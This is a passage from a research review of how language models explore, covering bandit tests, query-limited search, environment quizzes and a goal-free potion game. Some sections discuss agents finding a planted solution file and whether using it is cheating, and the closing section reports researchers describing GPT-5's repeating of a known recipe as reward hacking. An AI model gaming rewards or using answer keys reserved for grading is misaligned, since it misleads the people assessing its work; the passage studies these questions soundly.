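They called a model greedy if it favoured the best of the few arms it had already tried. They measured this by coverage, the share of arms the model tried at least once. In 50-round games with ten arms, the 2B model covered 40% on average and the two larger models 65%. Without written reasoning, all three covered only about 25%. Coverage hardly grew after the tenth round. The wording mattered here too. The 27B model covered almost 90% of ten arms when the prompt numbered them instead of describing them as coloured buttons.

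Low coverage is not always a mistake. With 20 arms, the larger models had lower regret than UCB after 50 rounds, because UCB had spent much of the game trying out different arms. Schmied and colleagues attribute this result to the games being short. A tester who finds low coverage should run longer games before calling it a failure.

The second failure is frequency bias, a tendency to repeat whatever action is most common in the prompt, even if its reward is low. To measure it, the researchers wrote a short record of random play, repeated its last action up to 100 times, and checked which arm the model favoured next. They counted choosing the most frequent arm as "greedy" if that arm also had the best rewards, and as "frequent" only if another arm had better ones. The 2B model made frequent choices 96% of the time. The 27B model did so 14% of the time and mostly chose greedily instead. Schmied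 and colleagues suspect that frequency bias comes from pretraining.

The third failure is what they call the knowing-doing gap: a model works out the right action and then takes another. They told the 27B model to write down the UCB algorithm, calculate each arm's index and act on the result. In 87% of rounds, the model's calculations put the right arm on top. But in those rounds it chose that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it made a greedy choice. (Elsewhere the paper gives 89% for the correct calculations and 64% for the greedy choices.)

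In one example, the model had pressed green seven times and blue four times, and had not tried the other buttons. It gave the untried buttons an infinite index, as UCB requires, but added "We'll explore these later" and chose green.

The definitions limit what this result shows. A choice counted as greedy if it had the highest index among the arms already tried but not the highest overall. This is only possible while some arm is untried, so every greedy choice in the 58% passed over an untried arm. The 87% is also weak evidence about the model's arithmetic, because a calculation that gave an untried arm an infinite index counted as correct whatever the other numbers were. The test shows that the model kept putting off arms that, by its own calculations, it should have tried.

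Schmied and colleagues then had the model write out its reasoning before choosing an arm, and used reinforcement learning to make reasoning that led to higher rewards more likely. After 30,000 updates, the 2B model's regret had fallen and its coverage had risen by 12 percentage points, although coverage had dropped earlier in training. Its share of frequent choices fell from 70% to 35% in records with up to ten repeats, but stayed high in records with many more repeats. Adding a reward of 1 during training for each untried arm the model chose raised coverage further, from about 50% to 70%.

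The biggest improvement came from a simpler change, where the software made the model try every arm once at the start. The 27B model then did almost as well as UCB without further training. It could compare the arms reasonably well once it had some data on each, but it did not collect that data on its own.

### How training can lower regret and raise failures

Lower regret after training doesn't prove that a model explores better. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained some Qwen 2.5 models on bandits using the game's own rewards. Others learned from UCB, either by imitating its written calculations or by earning a reward whenever they chose the arm UCB would choose. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model in 64 games of 300 rounds with five arms. A suffix failure again means never choosing the best arm in the second half.

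| Player | Average reward | Best arm chosen | Greedy choices | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.79 | 63% | 65% | 0% |
| Trained on the game's rewards | 1.01 | 80% | 92% | 5% |
| Trained on UCB's calculations | 1.05 | 81% | 96% | 6% |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 97% | 9% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 95% | 5% |
| Greedy rule | 1.01 | 72% | 98% | 25% |

The model rewarded for matching UCB chose the best arm most often, but it also had the most suffix failures of any trained version, in six of 64 games (9%). A gap between six failures and none would arise by chance less than 3% of the time, but the gap between six and UCB's three could easily be due to chance.

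Both results can be true because regret is an average over games. Before training, the model chose the best arm fairly often in most games. After training, it chose the best arm either almost always or very rarely. Suppose one player picks the best arm in 63% of rounds in every game, which means 111 worse choices over 300 rounds. Another picks the best arm 95% of the time in nine games out of ten and never in the tenth. The second player averages only about 44 worse choices per game, despite failing completely in one game out of ten. A failed game adds more regret the longer it runs, so the riskier player looks better in a short test.

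Chen and colleagues trace the greed partly to the teacher. UCB explores early, but as its uncertainty shrinks it usually picks the arm with the highest average. A model that earns a reward for each match can therefore collect most of the rewards by choosing greedily. The version that trained this way settled on its own variant of the formula, which appeared in 98% of its written reasoning:

index = average + C × √(ln(n + 1) / n)

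Here n is the number of plays of that arm, and C sets the amount of exploration. UCB has ln t in place of ln(n + 1), where t is the total number of plays, so its bonus for a neglected arm keeps growing. The learned bonus stays the same until the model plays the arm again. For example, with C = 0.5, the value the researchers used for UCB, an arm that averages 0.2 after three plays has a UCB index of 0.77 at round 50 and 0.89 at round 300. Under the learned formula, its index stays at 0.54, so the model will never return to the arm if another arm's index stays above that.

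The model did not follow this formula exactly either. It often got the arithmetic wrong, and when it departed from the formula, it made the greedy choice more than 86% of the time.

A model trained to imitate UCB's calculations only on win-or-lose games made systematic mistakes when rewards were negative, and then often did not use its own results. Tests of a trained model should therefore use longer games and different rewards than training did.

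### What each remedy supplies

A summary of the history keeps track of past results for the model. In an ordinary bandit, the model needs only the number of plays and the average reward for each arm. In a contextual bandit, the tester has to decide what to keep. Harris and Slivkins tried showing only the past rounds whose contexts were closest to the current one, and grouping similar rounds and averaging their rewards. With contexts of two numbers, two arms, and 4,000 past rounds, which was more than GPT-4 could read at once, these methods let it choose correctly about 80% to 90% of the time when it answered without step-by-step reasoning. With contexts of five numbers and five arms, the best combination got GPT-4o to only about 60%.

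A code interpreter lets a model run programs, so it can do arithmetic reliably. GPT-4 with an interpreter did better than GPT-5.2 on the small numerical problem. But GPT-4o with an interpreter had the worst results of all on the text-based problem, perhaps because a model still has to choose what to calculate. Using an interpreter is also slower and more expensive. One GPT-4 experiment took more than six hours and cost about $70 with the interpreter, compared with under five minutes and a few dollars without it.

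Longer reasoning lets a model work through more before each choice. In the biased-button game by Guiomar and colleagues, GPT-5 without extended reasoning chose its tests almost independently of what it had seen. Even after 15 rounds, its final answer had only a 52% chance of being right, given the evidence it had gathered. Extended reasoning raised that to 80%. Reasoning improved the choice of tests less than the final answer. Too little thinking about the tests does not seem to be the reason, since one open model wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens when choosing tests and only 2,000 to 5,000 when naming the button.

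*DORA Explorer* supplies variety. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, point out that a higher temperature varies single tokens, which may change the wording of an answer without changing the action. Their method needs no training. It asks the model for a list of possible actions, scores each one by how probable and how evenly supported its tokens are, and draws one with a probability proportional to

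exp(λ × score)

When λ is 0, every action on the list is equally likely. At λ = 40, an action that scores 0.8 is chosen over one that scores 0.7 about 98% of the time. In the bandit test, λ rose from 0 to 40 over the game, so the choices were close to random at first and then increasingly followed the model's ranking.

They tested Llama-3.1 8B on the five-button game, with 500 rounds and 20 games per method. Summarising the history in the prompt wasn't enough for this model. At temperature 0, it had suffix failures in 90% of games and a regret of 90. Those averages fit a model that pressed the same button throughout each game, and that button was the best one in two of the 20 games. The greedy rule did much better, with failures in 47% of games and a regret of 49.

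DORA reduced the model's suffix failures to zero and its regret to 29, compared with 18 for UCB. But raising the temperature to 1.5 also eliminated the suffix failures and gave a regret of 35, so most of the improvement in this game came from randomness of any kind. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, raising the temperature from 0 to 1.5 cut the same model's score from 39% to zero, as more of its commands became invalid or incoherent, while DORA scored 45%. The model also got stuck in 185 loops with DORA, compared with more than 600 with each of the other prompting methods.

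Meta-reinforcement learning can reward a model for exploring during training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each attempt at a task is scored separately, so a failed attempt gets no reward even if it uncovers useful information. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, linked up to three attempts at the same task. After each failure, the model wrote a short reflection to read on the next attempt, and part of any later reward was credited to the earlier attempts. With their usual discount of 0.6 per attempt, the first attempt received 36% (0.6²) of the reward for a success on the third.

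They trained Qwen3-4B this way and compared it with versions trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. In Minesweeper, the linked version solved 44% of boards on the first attempt and 74% within three, while the best ordinary version solved 52% on the first attempt but only 55% within three. In a simulated shopping task, the linked version rose from 68% to 89% and the ordinary one from 73% to 75%. One would expect a model that explores to do slightly worse at first and much better later.

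The improvement could also come from learning more from mistakes. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the whole board is visible, so there is no hidden information to find. The linked version still improved from 42% to 56% over three attempts, while the ordinary one went from 42% to 44%. A tester could separate the two skills by giving both versions the same failed first attempt and comparing what they do next.

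Short reflections were more useful than a full record here as well. The linked version solved 80% of Minesweeper boards within three attempts when it was given only its reflections, 74% when it was also given the full record of earlier attempts, and 70% with the record alone. Variety was again not enough, since the model's attempts were most varied before any of this training, when it solved only 9% of boards within three attempts.

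### What a successful remedy says about the cause

| Change | If failures disappear, the model probably lacked |
|---|---|
| Put the counts and averages in the prompt | A reliable way to add up the record |
| Provide a code interpreter | Accurate arithmetic |
| Replace suggestive names with random strings | Only a reason to doubt the names |
| Make the model try every arm once | A tendency to try unknown arms |
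| Add randomness early in the game | Any variation in its choices |
| Train with rewards that carry over between attempts | Training in which exploring paid off |

If a model starts exploring once it gets a summary of how often it has played each arm, it was under-exploring because it had trouble keeping track of its choices, not because it lacked interest in the other arms. But failing with a summary doesn't show a lack of interest. Llama-3.1 8B failed even with one, but a model that chooses the same arm 500 times may not be using the summary at all, which is a more basic problem.

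Some remedies work regardless of why a model under-explores, so their success doesn't identify the cause. Early random choices, for example, would help almost any player that can later recognise the best arm. Combining remedies also makes the cause harder to identify. GPT-4's one successful prompt in 2024 included a hint, a summary and repeated requests to reason, so its success alone doesn't show which of them mattered. To find the cause, a tester should change one thing at a time, starting with random names and a quiz on a finished record, since both are easy to do.

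Making the model try every arm once comes closest to testing its inclination to explore, because it supplies only the choices the model did not make and gives no help with arithmetic. Gemma 2 27B nearly recovered with this change, which suggests that it could compare arms but had little tendency to try new ones. However, a model trained to continue text may be less likely to name an untried arm simply because that arm never appears in the list of past rounds. Listing every untried arm in the record with "0 plays" beside it would be an easy way to check this.

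## Testing exploration in tasks with tools and many steps

A bandit task has a handful of actions, and the tester knows which one is best. When a language model works as an agent, its actions are commands, search queries or moves in a game. Software carries out each action and adds the result to the prompt, often for dozens of steps. An agent can type almost anything, so testers can't just count how often it tries each option. They compare the agent's best result with that of a simple script, ask the agent questions about what it has seen, or plant useful information and check whether the agent uses it.

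### Searching with a limited number of queries

JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, gave models a fixed number of queries, usually 36 or 48, to find the best solution in a hidden environment. Only the best result counts, so a bad query does no harm beyond using up one of the allotted queries. All three tasks contain traps, which are mediocre solutions that are easy to find early.

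In HillSearch, the model names a number between 0 and 10 and learns the height of a hidden curve at that point. The curve has seven low hills, none higher than 5, and one narrow peak of height 20. The comparison script uses 80% of its queries on random points across the whole range and the rest on points near the best one found so far.

In TreeSearch, the model starts at the root of a tree and can query any node next to one it has already seen. Six gateways lead from the root to separate branches. In three branches, rewards start at 2, rise by 1 for six steps and then hardly grow. In the other three, rewards start at 1 but rise by 4 at every step, up to 45. The higher starting reward is a trap, but it is not hard to spot, because one step past the gateway a good branch gives 5 and a bad one gives 3. A player could check all six gateways and one node behind each with 12 queries, then reach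 the end of a good branch with ten more. The script picks nodes at random but favours those whose parent had a high reward.

In MaxSatSearch, the model sets 15 switches and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions they meet. Eighty of the conditions are identical and require four particular switches to be in the right positions. Getting only three of the four right meets none of these 80, so changing one switch at a time gives little guidance. A random setting meets all 80 one time in 16. The script tries random settings for half of its budget, then repeatedly flips one random switch in the best setting so far.

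The table gives average scores for a budget of 48 queries, where 1 is the highest possible reward. The second number in each cell is the best result from four separate runs of 12 queries.

| Player | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 / 0.66 | 0.71 / 0.96 | 0.45 / 0.63 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.27 / 0.30 | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.39 / 0.57 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.77 / 0.91 | 0.64 / 0.91 | 0.67 / 0.67 |
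| GPT-5-mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 / 0.79 | 0.54 / 0.66 | 0.66 / 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 / 0.75 | 0.63 / 0.94 | 0.78 / 0.76 |
| Simple script | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

In single runs, every model scored below the script on every task, and the overall result was the same in tests on 50 versions of each task. In the failed runs that the researchers examined, Qwen2.5-7B kept querying around a low hill, followed one branch to its end, or changed only a few switches at a time. As in bandit tasks, the runs split into good and bad ones, which the averages don't show. A HillSearch run that misses the peak can't score more than about 0.24, so GPT-5 must have found the peak in at least 63% of its runs.

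GPT-5 ran only with its reasoning set to minimal, so these scores may understate what it can do. More reasoning did not help GPT-5-mini, though, and made it do worse on two of the tasks. The researchers also designed both the traps and the scripts. Using 80% of the queries to explore suits a curve with a hidden peak but would waste queries on a single smooth hill. The results show that these models stop exploring too soon when something better is hidden, but not that they lose to simple scripts in general.

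A larger query budget helped less than it should have. GPT-5-mini scored 0.67 on TreeSearch with 36 queries, 0.64 with 48 and 0.73 with 60, although 22 well-chosen queries are enough for a perfect score. There were exceptions: for example, GPT-5's MaxSatSearch score rose from 0.68 with 36 queries to 0.78 with 48, a slightly bigger gain than the script's.

### Why four short runs can beat one long one

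Splitting the budget into four short runs raised most of the models' scores, even though the best possible single run is at least as good as any split. A single run could include all the queries from the four short runs, one after another, and find the same best result. Splitting could still help the models because they were not using the best possible strategy.

JafariRaviz and colleagues also worked out when splitting helps. If q(x) is the chance of success with budget x, then p separate runs beat one long run when

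1 − (1 − q(x/p))^p > q(x)

They assume that q(x) = c·x^α, with α between 0 and 1, so each extra query adds less to the chance of success than the one before. Under this assumption, splitting the budget into shorter runs helps as long as the budget, and therefore the chance of success, is below some threshold. For example, if α is ½, a run with a quarter of the budget has half the chance of success. If a full run succeeds 20% of the time, each short run succeeds 10% of the time, and at least one of four succeeds 34% of the time. But if a full run succeeds 95% of the time, at least one of four short runs succeeds only 92% of the time.

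A simpler explanation for the TreeSearch results is that eight of the ten model set-ups may hardly have compared the branches at all. A player that picks a gateway at random and goes straight down lands on a good branch half the time and averages about 0.7 with 48 queries. A good branch is 12 nodes long, so a run of 12 queries is just long enough to reach its end. Four such runs all miss the good branches only one time in 16, which gives an average of about 0.95. The eight set-ups had similar scores, between 0.63 and 0.71 in single runs and between 0.85 and 0.96 with four. If the good branches had been twice as long, the short runs would have ended halfway down. A tester who wants to split a budget should first check that a short run is long enough to succeed.

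Regular summaries also helped, as they did in bandits. Six summaries raised Qwen2.5-7B's HillSearch score from 0.33 to 0.62. But these summaries identified the parts of the range that the model had not searched and included a question about whether it was stuck, so they also gave it guidance on where to look next.

### What agents learn about their surroundings

An agent may complete a task and still know little about its environment. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a method called Task2Quiz. An agent first completes tasks in a text adventure game, then answers questions about the game's world. The benchmark has 30 worlds, 224 tasks and 1,967 questions. Software selects tasks that together cover all the reachable rooms and objects. The questions are about where things are, which rooms connect and in which direction, which key fits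 which lock, and the state of objects, such as whether a box is locked.

The table gives the share of tasks completed and of questions answered correctly, without any added memory system.

| Model | Tasks | All questions | Location | State of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 69% | 50% | 63% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64% | 54% | 68% | 28% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61% | 52% | 63% | 36% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34% | 59% | 63% | 44% |

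Qwen3-32B completed by far the fewest tasks but did best on the quiz. The researchers also tested the three open models with each of three memory systems, which store and retrieve notes on past events. All three systems lowered task success, and none raised the quiz score by more than two percentage points. Liu and colleagues conclude that task success is a poor guide to what an agent knows, and that the main bottleneck is a low tendency to explore. They point to the questions about details such as locked boxes, which an agent can answer only if it has tried the object.

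The scoring makes this second conclusion doubtful. If an agent never had the chance to learn a fact, the answer key marks the question as unanswerable, so the agent doesn't lose points for not knowing it. A low score on locked boxes must then come from forgetting what happened or from guessing instead of admitting ignorance, not simply from never having tried the box.

The same rule makes the models harder to compare. An agent that completes fewer tasks has probably seen less, so "unanswerable" is the correct answer to more of its questions, and Qwen3-32B's lead may partly reflect that difference. Counting the questions that an agent's own actions made answerable would measure exploration better. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) similarly measures the share of important places, objects and possible actions that an agent finds when it has no task.

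### Planting the answer where agents will see it

Exploring is of little use if an agent ignores what it finds. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer et al., 2026) tests what agents do when they find something useful they were not looking for. The paper calls the ability to recognise and investigate such things "environmental curiosity".

The researchers added a complete solution to each task in three existing benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software), the solution was in a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents manage email, music and payments through simulated apps, the help page listed an extra command with a note that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

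The researchers counted discovery and use separately. A run counts as a discovery if the solution's name shows up in the output of one of the agent's commands. It counts as an interaction if the agent then issues a command that mentions the solution, for example to open the file. Agents made ten attempts at each task. From these, the researchers estimated the chance that at least one of k attempts would include an interaction:

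interaction@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts, c is the number with an interaction, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The final score is the average over all tasks. If an agent opens the file in two attempts out of ten, interaction@1 is 20% but interaction@5 is 78%, so readers need to know k before comparing two scores.

The table shows how often agents discovered the solution and how often they interacted with it, both for k = 1.

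| Model | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81% / 37% | 98% / 17% | 98% / 0.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 79% / 50% | 53% / 6% | 100% / 0.3% |
| Command A Reasoning, fine-tuned on terminal tasks | 80% / 50% | 94% / 15% | 91% / 6% |

The gap was widest on AppWorld, where gpt-oss-120b saw the notice in 97.54% of runs but used the command in only 0.53%. The prompt there told agents to open the help page first, so the high discovery rate reflects that instruction more than exploration. With solutions available, gpt-oss-120b's success rate rose from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench, but by only 2.6 points on AppWorld and 1.0 on SWE-Bench.

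Apart from these three models, the researchers tested only GLM-4.5 and other fine-tuned versions of Command A Reasoning. They didn't test any of the leading closed models, so the results may not hold for those.

### What changes how often agents use the solution

Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning setting from low to high increased its interaction rate from 11% to 37% on Terminal-Bench and from under 1% to 17% on SWE-Bench. Part of the increase came from the model discovering the file more often, but among Terminal-Bench runs that discovered it, the share with an interaction also rose, from 18% to 46%. On AppWorld, the interaction rate stayed below 1% at every setting.

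The prompt also affected how often gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution. On Terminal-Bench, it did so in 23% of runs with a basic prompt, 29% when the prompt also told it to explore first, and 37% when the prompt required it to investigate every file it found. This last prompt also gave the best success rate on the original tasks, 44.5% compared with 40.0% for the basic one.

All the Terminal-Bench figures in the table also come from this prompt, so an agent that opened the file may only have been following an instruction, which agents that left it unopened failed to do. The 23% from the basic prompt is closer to what the model does on its own.

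Extra tools had the opposite effect. On SWE-Bench, Engländer and colleagues gave some agents a file editor in addition to the command line. The editor lowered gpt-oss-120b's interaction rate from 16.0% to 8.4% in one agent program (SWE-agent) and from 17.4% to 11.3% in another (Terminus). They suspect that an agent with an editor starts editing without looking around first. But in SWE-agent, the editor raised success on the original tasks from 5.8% to 50.8%. They write that the set-ups with the most environmental curiosity also perform best on the unmodified benchmarks, which is true of their Terminal-Bench prompts but not of the editor.

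The evidence on narrow fine-tuning is mixed. The researchers trained one version of Command A Reasoning on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader range of terminal tasks. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained version solved more tasks on the first attempt (44% compared with 35%) but used the planted solution in fewer runs (3.7% compared with 6.3%). Over ten attempts, the corresponding figures for use of the planted solution were 27% and 42%. The broader version also solved slightly more tasks over ten attempts, which suggests that its attempts were more varied.

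On SWE-Bench, however, a version trained only on software repairs used the solution in 21% of runs, compared with 15% for the broader version. There are no interaction rates for the model before this training, so the comparison can't show that training removed a tendency the model once had. The training data may have discouraged detours in all versions, because the researchers kept only the shortest successful run for each task.

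### Ignoring the answer or avoiding a cheat

An agent that leaves a planted answer alone may be avoiding what looks like cheating. It may also suspect a trap, a possibility that Engländer and colleagues examined. They had GLM-4.7 read the three turns after each discovery and sort the runs in which the agent didn't interact with the solution into five categories. GLM-4.7 attributed none of them to suspicion. For gpt-oss-120b, 97% of these runs on SWE-Bench and 78% on AppWorld never mentioned the solution. On Terminal-Bench, half never mentioned it, 45% mentioned it but made no plan to look at it, and 5% stated a preference for the agent's own approach.

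None of the five categories was for agents that thought using the solution would be cheating. GLM-4.7 would probably have classified such a run either as a mention without a plan or as a preference for the agent's own approach. Together these two categories cover about 3% of the runs on SWE-Bench and 22% on AppWorld, so stated concerns about cheating can't explain most of the results there. On Terminal-Bench they cover half the runs, so such concerns could explain more of the results. A model's written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to why it acts. All three prompts also told the agent to "complete the task all by yourself". In context this means not asking the user for help, but a model could take it as a reason to ignore a ready-made answer.

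Other experiments in the study help to separate the two explanations. gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution file in 95% of runs when the prompt told it to find and run the file. This shows that it can use the file, but the instruction also gives permission, so an agent that had been avoiding a cheat would do the same. A weaker prompt is more informative because it directs the agent's attention without saying that it may use the answer. When the agent first saw the file, the researchers inserted a message asking whether anything it had observed might be relevant, and interactions rose from 37% to 53%.

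The strongest evidence against the cheating explanation is that gpt-oss-120b interacted with the file almost as often when the researchers named it README.md, a standard name for a file of instructions (37.5% of runs), as when they named it solution.sh. Opening a README wouldn't count as cheating, so reluctance to cheat can't explain why the agent left that file alone in the other runs. Inattention is therefore the more likely explanation on Terminal-Bench. A direct test would present the same help as a colleague's notes that the agent may use in some runs, and as an answer key reserved for grading in others.

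Opening the file is also weak evidence of curiosity. The count includes any command that names the solution, even one that deletes it. And since the file is presented as a way to finish the agent's assigned task, an agent could sensibly open it just to succeed. A high interaction rate isn't always desirable, since a developer may well want an agent to leave an answer key alone.

### Stronger results from newer models

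Some newer models explore unfamiliar environments well. In *ExplorationBench*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) gave ten systems a small programming language with a manual that was partly wrong. For example, a command to print 100 printed 127. Each system could make up to 48 calls to test the language, and then had to solve 70 new problems without tools. In its best run, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 3.8% before it made these calls to 89.0% afterwards. When the systems had extra turns to think but no feedback from the language, none scored above 11%.

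But the runs were unreliable. Kimi K3's three runs ended at scores ranging from 5.7% to 79.0%. Nine of the ten systems did worse when they were given the tests from their own best run than when they chose those tests as they went along. This suggests that choosing one's own tests helps, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because it sets the best of three runs against a single replay.

Choosing good tests is still difficult when the environment changes. In *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), agents must work out a hidden rule for choosing among four responses, and the rule changes partway through without warning. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67 and GPT-6 Sol 62, the two best results among eight models. Forcing agents to test more raised the average from 34 to 54 tests per game but lowered scores by two points.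 Letting them keep the record of cases they had already decided raised scores by about nine points. Wang and colleagues infer that agents choose uninformative tests, but did not measure this directly.

The clearest progress is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions in which the player must discover both the rules and the goal. Under the scoring rule in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an agent that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline earns only 25% for that level. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the later GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. With its reasoning preserved, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.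 The gap between the two scores suggests that testers could mistake an agent that loses track of what it has learned for one that explores badly.

AI systems also solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, which would be hard to explain unless they could search effectively. But mathematics suits them because a failed attempt uses only computing time and a finished proof can be checked. A system can therefore make many attempts and keep the one that works, much as four short runs beat one long run in TreeSearch. This success means the claim that models cannot explore is too broad, but it doesn't show that a model will explore well in a single run, with few queries and no way to start again.

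## Watching what models do when no goal is set

In most of the tests so far, information helped a model win more rounds, find a higher peak or finish a task, so exploring well was not evidence of drive. A setting with no assigned goal is a better test, because the model must then have some reason to explore other than reward. Psychologists often work this way too. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, note that most recent curiosity research lets people request information they cannot act on.

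Without a reward, testers have no standard for judging a model's choices as right or wrong, so they have to compare the model with people or count what it discovers. It is also hard to remove every goal, because a model always starts from a prompt. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) points out that the goals an agent sets for itself are "always constrained by its implementation or system prompt", however vague that prompt is.

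Instructions affect people's exploration as well. Ten and colleagues had 382 people guess which food cartoon monsters liked. In three of the four families of monsters, a rule linked a monster's looks to its food, and in the fourth the food was random. After some practice, everyone had 250 turns and could pick any family each time. The researchers told 196 people to learn as much as possible for a test, and the other 186 to choose as they wished. The first group spent 37% of its turns on the random family, where there was nothing to learn, while the second group chose the easiest family most often. Even so, 52 people in the second group (28%) mastered all three learnable families without being asked, compared with 88 (45%) in the first.

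### Six potions and a surprise test

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tests five language models on a game in which players choose their own goals. It compares them with 175 students who had played the game for an earlier study, *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, 2024).

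The player can try to make six potions. Four need two ingredients and two need four, always chosen from four options. Order matters and no ingredient can appear twice, so a two-ingredient potion has 12 possible recipes (4 × 3) and a four-ingredient potion has 24 (4 × 3 × 2 × 1). Each potion has only one correct recipe. A flask fills up if an attempt works and stays empty otherwise.

After 12 practice trials with assigned potions, the player has 144 free trials and chooses which potion to make at the start of each. The player then takes a surprise test, making every potion four times without seeing whether the attempts work. The students got no extra money or course credit for learning the recipes.

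There was enough time to learn how to make all six potions. They have 96 possible recipes between them, so a player who never repeated a failed attempt would find the six correct ones in about 51 trials on average and 96 at worst.

The models played a text version, with the record of all earlier trials in the prompt, and each completed 50 runs. One of them, Centaur, is a model that its developers fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. In the table, "variety" is e^H, where

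H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

and p_i is the share of free trials that went to potion i. It equals 6 if the player chose all the potions equally often and 1 if the player always chose the same one.

| Player | Correct in free trials | Correct at test | Same potion as last time | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.40 | 0.64 | 54% | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.70 | 0.99 | 53% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 93% | 1.1 |
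| Qwen3 32B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 94% | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 93% | 1.1 |
| Centaur | 0.26 | 0.17 | 35% | 4.1 |

People did better at the test than in the free trials because they had spent many of those trials on potions they hadn't solved yet. The formula that best fitted their choices combined their success rate on each potion with the share of its possible recipes still untried:

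1 − (recipes tried ÷ recipes possible)

This share drops to zero once the player finds the right recipe. After nine failed recipes out of 12, it is 0.25, although the success rate has not changed. In 2024, Molinaro and colleagues called this hidden progress "latent learning progress". People tended to choose potions they were close to solving. Many also returned to solved ones, apparently to memorise them.

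GPT-5 usually found the recipe for one easy potion and then kept making it. Its test score is about what a player would average by knowing one two-ingredient recipe and guessing the rest, which is (1 + 3/12 + 2/24) ÷ 6, or 0.22. Qwen3 did much the same.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stayed with one potion, usually the first on the list, but didn't solve it. In at least half of its runs, it never filled a flask in the free trials. Random guessing would almost certainly have worked at least once in that many attempts, so the model must have kept repeating recipes that had already failed. Its result gives little evidence of what it would do after finding a recipe that worked.

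Centaur switched potions more often than people did and learned little. It repeated its previous choice in 99% of trials at temperature 0 and 35% at temperature 1, so most of its switching came from random sampling.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the exception, learned nearly every recipe in nearly every run, although nothing in the game rewarded this. It switched potions about as often as people did and sometimes rehearsed the solved potions in a fixed order. But its runs were more alike than people's, and on the test it rarely worked out two extra potions whose recipes followed from the others (0.09 correct, compared with 0.15 for people).

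### What reasoning, personas and new wording changed

Molinaro and colleagues repeated the game with several changes. Each cell shows the share correct in the free trials, followed by the share correct at the test.

| Version | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 / 0.99 | 0.87 / 0.22 | 0.68 / 0.19 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.79 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.32 | 0.85 / 0.38 |
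| Student persona | 0.77 / 0.98 | 0.88 / 0.23 | 0.68 / 0.20 |
| Acrobatic moves instead of potions | 0.59 / 0.96 | 0.95 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.23 |
| Invented words | 0.64 / 0.98 | 0.95 / 0.28 | 0.72 / 0.22 |

Reasoning helped Qwen3 the most, reducing how often it repeated its last potion from 94% to 69% and doubling its test score. GPT-5 repeated its last potion even more often with reasoning, 98% of the time. If GPT-5 had stayed with one potion only because it answered too quickly, reasoning should have made it switch more.

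The persona was a student taking part for course credit. It had almost no effect on GPT-5 or Qwen3, but it made Gemini less like a typical student. With the persona, Gemini went through all six potions in a fixed order about ten times per run, compared with about twice for people.

Changing the wording mattered mainly for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its proportion correct in the free trials rose from 0.07 with the potion version to 0.45 with acrobatic moves, but only to 0.17 with invented words. A tester who used only the potion version would have underestimated how well it can search.

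### Obedience or indifference

The text prompt contains no instruction to do well or to learn, but it describes a game "where you create potions" and explains that a correct recipe fills the flask. A model trained with rewards for correct answers could easily treat a full flask as the goal. Repeating a known recipe would then be the best way to play, and GPT-5's lack of exploration would come from following an implied goal. Molinaro and colleagues call the pattern "reward hacking", but using that term assumes that the flask is a reward.

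People and models had slightly different instructions. People read that they were "welcome to try and make the same potion again or choose a different one" and that the game would become clearer as they kept trying. The models' prompt had neither line, but it labeled the free trials "Learning" in the record, which could have been a hint.

Some people played the way GPT-5 did. In the 2024 study, a group of eight kept choosing a few potions they could already make, and their scores fell from 0.67 in the free trials to 0.46 at the test. One participant with a similar strategy explained, "I used the one that let me win each time," although the game had no prize.

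The persona prompt, which says "you want to do your best", changed almost nothing, but this doesn't settle the question. The extra line would have no effect if GPT-5 was already trying to do its best, or if it had no interest in the other potions.

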